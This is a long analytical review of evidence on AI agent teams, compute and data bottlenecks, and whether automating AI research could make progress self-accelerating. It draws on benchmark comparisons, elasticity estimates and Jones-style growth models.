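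Many comparisons between single agents and teams let the team use more tokens (the units of text that models read and write). On Anthropic's own test of web research, a team led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2 per cent better than Claude Opus 4 alone. But Anthropic also reports that, compared with a chat, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens and a team about 15 times as many, so the team may have used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. Anthropic thinks that teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens.

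In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave the single agent and each team the same total number of steps. Depending on the kind of team, the agents worked separately, debated with one another, reported to a coordinator, or both debated and reported to a coordinator.

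The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than single agents, because different agents could study a company's legal filings, news and operations at the same time. In a planning test based on the game *Minecraft*, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

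Teams of agents did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average, and 2 to 15 per cent worse on real software problems. Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded at more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. Better models should therefore need teams less for any given task, but researchers will give those models harder tasks.

The teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance, depending on their structure. If the time AI takes rose by the same factor, the speed-up of 4.2 in the earlier example would fall to between 2.2 and 3.8. The loss would be smaller if agents worked in parallel, and larger if people had to coordinate them.

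Kim and colleagues estimate that teams whose agents never communicate amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, as estimated from records of the agents' steps. But teams failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did.

They classified the failures using a scheme by Cemri and colleagues, who had found 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. The scheme distinguishes badly specified work, misunderstandings between agents, and failures to check results. Only the misunderstandings are specific to teams, since a single agent can also start from a bad specification or skip a check.

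Two other comparisons found little or no benefit from teams. *PACE* (2026) looks at question-answering tests by Tran and Kiela, in which single agents did slightly better than debating teams at every thinking budget from 500 tokens upwards. In *At Equal Inference Cost*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) divided simulated household tasks among a planner, an executor and a critic, all running on the same small model. They gave the team and a single agent the same number of model calls for improving their prompts. The team succeeded at 76.9 per cent of the tasks and the single agent at 75.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The team also made 1.8 times as many calls per task. The planner and the critic had little influence on what the executor did. A small model may be too weak to play three roles well.

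### Teams on AI research tasks

AI research often takes longer than these benchmark tasks, and agents doing it can often measure whether an idea has worked. Both conditions seem to favour teams. Wang and colleagues tested 100 agents on 12 tasks, including machine-learning problems and writing fast programs for AI chips. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and a program scored every attempt. The agents worked alone or in teams of ten that shared an online forum, and on four tasks all 100 also worked as a single team.

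Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27 per cent higher on average. They also beat the single team of 100 on all four tasks where the two were compared, by 8 to 30 per cent. The evidence on very large teams is limited, with only one to five runs for each size. The forum also showed members of the largest teams only some of the posts.

On one machine-learning task, a single agent averaged 52.1 points, the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1, and a team of ten that shared discoveries averaged 79.0. Trying ten times therefore accounts for about 17 of the 27 points that the team gained over a single agent, and sharing discoveries accounts for the other 10.

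Separate attempts soon bring diminishing returns. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 attempts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Going from 10 attempts to 1,000 thus takes a hundred times as much work and roughly doubles the gain. Communication between agents raises the quality of each attempt, but in a large team it also leads them to copy the current best solution and stop exploring others.

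Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave four agents 96 hours to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4 per cent accuracy. The best program written by a team was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 bytes for the best by agents working separately and 2,461 bytes for the best known human solution.

These agents had equal time, but not necessarily equal computing. In a separate test on unfamiliar puzzle games, Park and colleagues found that communicating agents used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents, but separate agents would have needed about four to five times as many tokens as the teams to solve as many games. Separate agents did better when each could write no more than about 400,000 tokens, because reading and posting messages took effort before it brought any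 benefit. Two communicating agents also did no better than two separate attempts on computer tasks where the agents could not reliably tell which partial solution was better. Research directions are often similarly hard to compare, so these results probably overstate how much teams would help in choosing them.

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to everyday AI research. Agents edited a program that trains a small language model, trying to make the model predict text better. A single agent improved the program at first and then levelled off. Parallel workers, whose changes a coordinator merged, made faster early progress. Three specialists editing the same code in turn were more likely to break it, but this arrangement seemed better suited to deep changes when training runs were longer.

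The test did not hold compute equal. Shen and colleagues limited the time for each training run, but the parallel workers and their coordinator could make up to four runs per round while the single agent made one. The teams could also use a stronger model. The parallel workers' early lead may have come partly from making more runs.

### One integrated agent or many services

Shah and Ngo expected single agents to overtake collections of services because many tasks do not divide easily. The *Minecraft* and software results support this view. But on long research tasks with a clear score, groups of agents beat the best result from the same number of agents working separately, so single agents are not better at every kind of task.

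The most successful groups do not look much like Drexler's pipeline either. Wang and colleagues' agents were copies of one general model, and nobody assigned them roles. Each was an integrated agent that could work on the whole problem, which fits Shah's view of what an individual system would do. They also shared a public stock of discoveries, which fits Drexler's view of where improvement accumulates.

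Drexler also replies that a broad system can coordinate narrower ones without doing all their work. Samway and colleagues' combination of a strong lead agent with cheap planners is a small example. But when Wang and colleagues had one manager agent assign all the work and let the others communicate only through it, these teams did worse on three tasks than the same number of separate agents, because workers had to wait for the manager. The manager ran on the same small model as its workers, however, so this was a poor test of a broad system directing narrow ones. None of these experiments used systems trained specially for their part of the work, and Drexler would expect much of the gain from specialisation to come from such training.

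Which side is right may not matter much for estimating the pace of progress. If an agent can carry out a whole project, a developer will divide the project only when that works better, so the overhead of a pipeline cannot make research slower than it would be with the best single agent. Overhead has its full effect only while no agent can do the whole project, and during that time people also have to do much of the coordinating.

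### AI teams compared with human teams

AI teams have some clear advantages over human teams. A developer can copy an agent together with everything in its context window, so a new team member can start with an existing member's knowledge. Agents also read messages in seconds. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, six of eight teammates adopted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes, whereas a human group might have waited until its next meeting.

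This speed makes it easier for a whole team to settle on one idea too early. Wang and colleagues cite research that found the same problem in human groups, where dense communication spreads good solutions quickly but ends exploration early. The problem could be worse for AI because copies of one model have the same training and are likely to think of similar ideas. A thousand copies might have a lower λ than a thousand people. One remedy is to keep small teams apart, which is easier for AI developers than for a university because they can discard the work of nine teams out of ten without ending anyone's career.

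Agents can also manage other agents poorly. Some of Samway and colleagues' lead agents could keep working while their helpers ran, and they often acted on partial results or finished before the helpers did. This lowered scores by about 6 points until the researchers told the leads to collect every report first. Early versions of Anthropic's system started 50 agents for simple queries.

Adding members to a team of AI agents eventually creates more work than it saves, as it does in human teams. In 1975 the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI agents that build applications. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams.

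None of these experiments tested human teams on the same tasks, so nobody can yet say how the total losses from dividing the work compare between human and AI teams. AI teams very probably lose less time at each hand-off, which justifies a smaller h when AI systems do the coordinating. The evidence that they avoid duplicated ideas is much weaker, so an estimate that sets λ close to 1 for many copies would need a separate argument for that value.

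## Limits set by experiments, computing power and data

Automated researchers still have to test their ideas, no matter how many of them there are or how well they coordinate. Testing an idea usually means training a model and measuring the result, which requires chips. In the 40-week project, better programming tools did not shorten the 6 weeks spent waiting for experiments. Automated researchers also run on chips, so a laboratory that adds more of them may have less computing power left for experiments.

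Extra researchers could make up for some of this by choosing experiments more carefully and learning more from each one. How much they could make up for depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between research labour and experimental compute.

### Ten times the labour on the same chips

Suppose research labour grows tenfold, experimental compute stays fixed, and both have equal weight (these numbers are invented). If L is labour and E is experimental compute, each measured relative to its starting level, the standard formula is

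research effort = (½L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½E^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1, where this formula breaks down, research effort is the square root of L × E. With E fixed at 1, the results are:

| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

At σ = 0.5, multiplying labour by ten brings research effort most of the way to its ceiling of 2, and a million more researchers would add almost nothing. The ceiling also depends on the weights. If experimental compute had a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the ceiling would be 5.

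The ceiling can still be high when σ is below 1. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a value equivalent to σ = 0.83. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster, so a year of progress would take less than two weeks. The post also quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other.

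### Two estimates with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a firm has a reason to use more compute per employee, especially if compute can replace labour. If the relative price of labour doubles, the firm uses four times as much compute per employee when σ is 2, but doesn't change the ratio when σ is 0.

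Their first version of the model measures research compute as an amount of computation and gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labour could replace experimental compute quite easily. The second version measures how many experiments near the size of its largest models a firm could run, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

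The disagreement is about whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Over the decade, computing became much cheaper relative to wages and firms spent a growing share of their money on it, which looks like they were substituting computing for labor. But the largest training runs grew faster than computing became cheaper. If the price of computing falls by a factor of 10 while the largest run grows by a factor of 100 (invented numbers), an experiment a tenth the size of the largest run costs 10 times as much as before. Firms that spend a growing share on experiments even as each one gets more expensive probably can't do without them.

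Whitfill and Wu show that an intelligence explosion with fixed compute is plausible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become so much easier to find as algorithms improve that human researchers could have set one off without AI. They consider that fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every firm in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs they were studying. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first is also sensitive to method, since calculating the price of computing differently lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89. Cunningham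 and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### What laboratories spend on experiments

Research probably uses far more than a third of training compute if it includes everything except the final training runs for released models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared this with the spending that two Chinese developers published when they went public.

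| Company | Period of spending | Computing for R&D | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder includes experiments, generating synthetic data (training material that models produce) and training models that the companies never released. The figures are shares of spending rather than of computation, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final training runs do. The OpenAI figure depends partly on projections that the company gave investors before the year ended.

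If the ratio of research to training compute stayed constant, Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ don't depend on its level. A change in the ratio over time would distort them, but a single estimate of the ratio for each company isn't enough to tell whether it changed.

The high share shows that laboratories value experiments, but not that they could make no progress without more of them. A firm may buy computing power because nothing can replace it, or because it is cheaper than hiring. The figures do show that laboratories can shift little more computing power to experiments. If OpenAI had cancelled all its final training runs in 2024, it would have had only about 11 per cent more to spend on everything else. Laboratories can instead buy more computing power, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose to about $9 billion in 2025.

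Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that the debate is based on weak data, and that experiments are now the best way to improve it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, possibly using AI agents as the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

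A doubling may be too small a change to ask about, though. In the equal-weight example, doubling labour raises research effort by 33 per cent at σ = 0.5 and by 46 per cent at σ = 2, and a manager's guess could easily be off by more than that difference. A tenfold change would separate the two cases much more clearly, and AI agents make such a change easier to test.

### Learning from small models

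Researchers can often avoid large experiments by testing an idea on a small model. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted the full-size result, a laboratory could run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-size test. But Whitfill and Wu point out that this fixed advantage changes neither σ nor the conditions for an explosion. To keep avoiding the limit set by computing power, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting full-size results from small tests.

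A report from the research organisation Forethought suggests another way around limited computing power. Better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster on the same chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that this doesn't help if experiments have to match the scale of the largest models. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for two full-size experiments, and a new algorithm halves the computing needed to match its best model. If the laboratory uses the same amount of computing as before to train a better model, a full-size experiment also needs as much as before, and the laboratory can still run only two.

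Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on small experiments mixed. They cite two studies of scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, training data and compute, as examples of successful extrapolation. But the first, by Kaplan and colleagues (2020), also shows how extrapolation can go wrong. It used scaling laws to work out how developers should divide a growing compute budget between larger models and more data, and it gave too little to data, partly because the models it studied were too small. The second study, known as Chinchilla after the model it introduced, corrected the formula in 2022.

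The problem may be worst for the most valuable ideas. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports research showing that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate.

### Improvements that work only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, reversed individual improvements, and measured how much more computing power it then took to train the model to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements had each raised training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate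 effects would give 21.7 times. Even with published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total gain at small scale was below 100 times.

Much of the missing progress seems to appear only at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. When they extrapolated the trend to 2023 compute budgets, the switch to transformers contributed a factor of about 350 and the Chinchilla correction another factor of 3.7 to a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times.

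Measured "algorithmic progress" therefore depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. If a developer trained ever larger models with the same modern algorithm, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM with the same computing budget would grow by about 63 per cent a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as budgets grow, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay at about 2 times, which amounts to zero progress. A measured rise in algorithmic efficiency may therefore come from buying more chips rather than from new research.

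Developers with the most computing power have gained the most from shared discoveries. A small firm can read the same papers and use the same software but may get only a fraction of the benefit.

The estimate of these large gains relies on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so their conclusion about large models is open to the same doubt as other predictions from small experiments. They also didn't compare training datasets, and their study stops in 2023, before developers relied heavily on training models to reason. Their finding that gains are modest at small scale is more certain than their estimate of the exact size of the gains at large scale.

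Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme model to show what such improvements could mean for automated research. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and T training compute. Then

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) means whichever is smaller. If T is 10 (an invented figure), raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 then adds nothing, because there isn't enough training compute to use the better algorithms. If T later doubles to 20, capability rises to 400. In the more usual model, where capability is simply A × T, the same rise in A would have multiplied capability by 100.

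Cunningham and colleagues also reply to this pessimistic case. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at scale because they expected to keep scaling up. If computing power stopped growing, AI researchers could look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

The reply is reasonable, but little evidence supports it. Many researchers had only small budgets between 2012 and 2023, yet small-scale efficiency seems to have risen less than a hundredfold. But Gundlach and colleagues focused on methods that became common in large models, so they may have missed methods that work well in small ones. How soon laboratories would need such methods depends on how fast the supply of chips grows.

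### Data as a separate limit

A laboratory with plenty of chips could still run short of training data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers also train models on expert demonstrations, but people may struggle to provide useful ones for models that are better than they are.

Some of what is called algorithmic progress may also have come from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most of it did, through work ranging from filtering web pages to preparing material for the later stages of training. They think filtering was probably a one-time gain. Material for later training seems easier to expand, and AI systems could help by designing practice tasks.

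In mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers, developers already get around the shortage of training data by training models on their own successful attempts. This method also suits much of AI research. In biology, feedback may have to come from slow and expensive laboratory experiments. To use invented figures, an agent that waits ten minutes for each result can go through more than 50,000 rounds of trial and error in a year, while one that waits three months can go through only four. Running many experiments at once helps, but any experiment that depends on an earlier result still has to wait for it.

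A shortage of biological data would not necessarily slow the automation of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the wider economy. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI depends only on the narrow ones. AI could therefore improve very quickly at programming, mathematics and parts of AI research while its usefulness in medicine grew slowly. The gap might later close if a narrow system found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, because they could then make progress in fields where data are scarce.

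## Whether faster research keeps accelerating

A laboratory that doubles its pace of research may stay at the new pace, slow down again as ideas become harder to find, or speed up further because faster research gives it better AI systems to do the research. If it keeps speeding up without more people or chips, the acceleration is self-sustaining. Otherwise, AI has given research a one-time boost, possibly a large one.

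### Jones's equation

Most calculations start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy. For AI research, it becomes

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant reflecting how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, as before, reflects how much researchers duplicate one another's work, while β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing the equation by A shows that the percentage growth of efficiency is proportional to L^λ ÷ A^β. If β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts its growth rate by about 24 per cent when research labour stays the same.

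Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4 (both values are invented), and a laboratory's research labour undergoes a single tenfold increase. Efficiency starts to grow about four times as fast. But each gain makes the next one harder, and growth is back to its old pace by the time efficiency has risen about 32-fold. That factor is 10 raised to the power λ/β. The ratio λ/β, here 1.5, is the return to research, r.

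When AI does all the research, higher efficiency also increases labour, because the laboratory can run more AI researchers on the same chips. L becomes C × A, where C is the computing power for running them. In the example, ten times the labour was enough for a 32-fold gain in efficiency. That gain would provide 32 times the labour, so growth would speed up. If r were 0.8, ten times the labour would be enough for only a 6-fold gain, so labour would grow too slowly to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find, and progress would slow down.

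Replacing L with C × A makes percentage growth proportional to C^λ × A^(λ−β). If C is fixed, percentage growth rises with efficiency only if λ is greater than β, meaning r is above 1. The table compares two invented cases in which the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 0.87 | 1.07 |
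| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 7.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 11.2 months |
| All ten doublings | 35 months | 84 months |

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* makes the same substitution in its simulations, which keep computing power constant and let research labour grow in proportion to software quality.

AI can still progress a great deal when r is below 1. Suppose the laboratory in the right-hand column gets a tenfold increase in labour on the day it automates its research. Growth jumps to 2.5 times its old pace and then slowly declines. Economists would say that this process fizzles out, but growth stays above its old pace until efficiency has risen 10,000-fold.

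The letter r is confusing because Ord uses it for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which is the exponent of A after the substitution. Progress accelerates when either quantity is above 1, but their values usually differ. In the left-hand column of the table, λ/β is 1.5 and Ord's r is 1.2.

Ord also points out that this equation describes an efficiency or labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become cheaper to run and more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards the result as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

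### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. If both rates were steady, r is the rate of improvement divided by the growth rate of effort. Between 1948 and 2014, for example, US productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, which gives an r of about 0.27.

This simple division can give a badly wrong answer, as *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows for the chess program Stockfish. The program's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year, and the number of tests its developers ran, a measure of their effort, grew by 23 per cent, so the division gives an r of 2.4. But effort and efficiency had not grown steadily together. When Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to the program's detailed history, including a jump in 2020 when it gained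 a neural network, they estimated r at 0.83. The standard error was 0.15, so the true value could still be slightly above 1.

The data on AI research are not as good as the data on Stockfish. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each of three subfields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by counting published papers. They used a method from Erdil and colleagues that starts with a very wide range of possible values and narrows it to those that fit the data.

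The central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest, for language models, had a 90 per cent interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values well below 1.

Paper counts are a poor measure of effort because subfields use each other's ideas. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections between network layers, an idea that came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025, and their figures give an r of just under 1. This estimate leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also uses. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

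The true r could also be lower or higher than these estimates for other reasons. Chan and colleagues note that training compute grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the gains credited to research may have depended on larger training runs, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, and a few brilliant researchers may achieve things that any number of mediocre ones cannot. Both would make the true r higher than estimated.

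The estimates may also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. They use the cost of training a model, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on the cost of running each one. If only training became cheaper, the laboratory could still train better models, but nobody knows how many extra researchers a better model is worth.

A fixed supply of chips could matter more than any of these problems. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. If only labour grows, and labour can partly replace experiments, r is effectively a third of its estimated value, which puts all their estimates below 1.

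Several estimates are close to the threshold even before that correction. Tadepalli's efficiency return, another ratio of this kind, is 1.07, and Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1. The evidence is therefore consistent with fully automated research either speeding up or slowing down.

### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, and research reaches ten times its starting pace after 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly today's pace, nine doublings take about 17 months. Research would then make as much progress in about five weeks as it now makes in a year.

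The calculation assumes that r stays the same while efficiency rises several hundredfold and that nothing else slows research down. It also leaves out any jump in labour at the moment of full automation, which would shorten the time.

A less obvious weakness is the value of λ. A value of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers would raise output by a factor of 2.6, as if researchers never got in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, but hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number. That is reasonable, because when effort and efficiency grow together, their ratio can be estimated much more precisely than the separate exponents. Because of this problem, 67 years of American productivity data provide about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would.

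But the time to a tenfold pace depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. The same calculation gives very different answers for the same r:

| λ | β | r | Time to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 44 months |

An r only slightly above 1 would barely accelerate research. If r were 1.07 and λ were 0.6, efficiency would have to double more than 80 times before research was ten times as fast, and research would surely run into physical limits long before then. An r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an intelligence explosion from software alone.

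### Before AI does all the research

The condition that r must be above 1 applies once AI does everything. While people still do part of the research, a gain in efficiency raises research effort by less. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by splitting the feedback loop into three elasticities:

- **Return to research:** how much efficiency grows when research effort grows.
- **Capability response:** how much AI capability rises when efficiency rises.
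- **Research response:** how much research effort rises when AI capability rises.

Acceleration is self-sustaining if the three factors multiply to more than 1. If AI did all the research and effort rose in proportion to efficiency, the capability and research responses would multiply to 1, so the condition would reduce to the earlier one, that r must be above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year while staff and experimental compute have also roughly tripled. To measure how capability responds, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises by about 6.5 points whenever training compute increases by a factor of 2.7. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so one more ECI point takes roughly a 15 per cent gain in efficiency.

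With a return to research of 1, a laboratory that gains one ECI point by making its algorithms 15 per cent more efficient needs 15 per cent more research effort to keep its pace. The threshold for the research response is therefore 15 per cent per ECI point, and progress accelerates if the extra point adds more effort than that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching to it raised research productivity by more than 15 per cent.

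Nobody has measured that effect directly. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate it from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency increases research effort by about 48 per cent. The increase would have to be 100 per cent for research to accelerate by itself, so on these figures it is not doing so.

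### How far to trust 15 and 9 per cent

The threshold of 15 per cent depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving, and published estimates of that disagree widely. If research effort triples each year and the capability response stays at 6.5, the results are:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
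| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

If the yearly gain were tenfold, the rough estimate of 9 per cent would already be above the threshold. The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Laboratories have greatly increased the computing power they use to run AI researchers. If this has made effort grow faster than threefold, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

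The 9 per cent figure is even less certain, because the fourfold gain comes from staff who used Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point lead belongs to a different model, Opus 4.8. Staff probably also overestimated the gain. If it was twofold, as the median respondent in METR's survey reported, the figure falls to about 4 per cent per point. Research also needs computing power, which doesn't increase when staff become more productive. If computing makes up two-thirds of research effort, even a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises total effort by only about 3 per cent per point.

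These corrections all lower the figure, but the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, so the current value could be much higher. As an invented example, suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4. The average would still be 9 per cent, but the gain would have risen from 6 per cent per point to 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Under Amdahl's law, the gain should rise in this way as the human share of the work shrinks. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the figure to be rising, and point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

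Spending data offer another way to estimate the research response. If a laboratory spends its money efficiently, the effect of more AI labour on research effort depends on AI labour's share of research spending. If that share is half, one per cent more AI labour raises research effort by 0.5 per cent. Studies from 2023 suggest that one ECI point has the same effect as 15 to 30 per cent more computing power for running AI researchers. Even at 30 per cent, AI labour would have to make up about half of research spending for one point to add 15 per cent to research effort. No laboratory publishes that share, but it was probably small until recently. This calculation makes self-sustaining acceleration look further off than the staff survey does, though the 2023 studies may no longer apply.

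In a note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They do not think it rules out a rapid and extended acceleration. That seems right, since a plausible change to either number could reverse the conclusion.

### Feedback between firms

A company could calculate its own feedback correctly and still miss part of the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold from a model in which each improvement leads to further improvements after a delay. Burtsev multiplies the help that better AI could give to research by the share of that help that survives testing and reaches the next system, then divides by how quickly progress gets harder. Progress amplifies itself if the result is above 1.

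In Burtsev's model, a group of firms can be above the threshold even when every member is below it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.6 further improvements there and 0.5 at the other. Neither would sustain the process alone, but together they produce 1.1 new improvements for each old one. This is close to Drexler's picture, in which improvement builds up in a shared stock of technology. Secrecy could therefore slow the whole field even if it helps the firm that keeps the secret.

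Burtsev's model also shows why a steep capability curve is poor evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. More money and staff can speed up progress without changing whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, and a system that has just crossed the threshold may speed up too slowly for anyone to notice. The paper is purely theoretical, and its numbers are illustrations rather than estimates.

### How an acceleration could stall

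The return to research could fall because AI systems quickly find the easy improvements and then get stuck. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed.

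This is good evidence against treating extra copies of today's models as extra researchers. In Jones's equation, it would mean λ for these copies soon drops towards zero. It is weaker evidence against the feedback loop as a whole, because a better model might find improvements that the old one missed. For acceleration to continue, each new generation would have to get stuck considerably later than the last. The published results come from a single run on one problem, which is too little to tell whether that is happening.

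Progress could also accelerate only in the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms. For example, suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 0.87 times as long as the previous one, as in the first case above, but adds only 0.8 times as much broad ability (an invented figure). Growth in broad ability then slows by about 8 per cent with each doubling, even though research on algorithms keeps speeding up. A narrow acceleration would still matter a great deal for software, mathematics and computer security. But a forecaster who relied on tests of programming and mathematics would expect the rest of the economy to change much sooner than it did.

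Progress may also come in spurts, with AI greatly improving one part of a system until another part limits further gains. Suppose, for illustration, that training a model takes 100 units of computation, 50 for each of two processes, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Doubling that process's efficiency cuts the total to 75 units. A second doubling cuts it to 62.5, and a third to about 56. The gains in overall efficiency shrink from 33 per cent to 20 and then 11, and training never takes fewer than 50 units, however efficient that process becomes.

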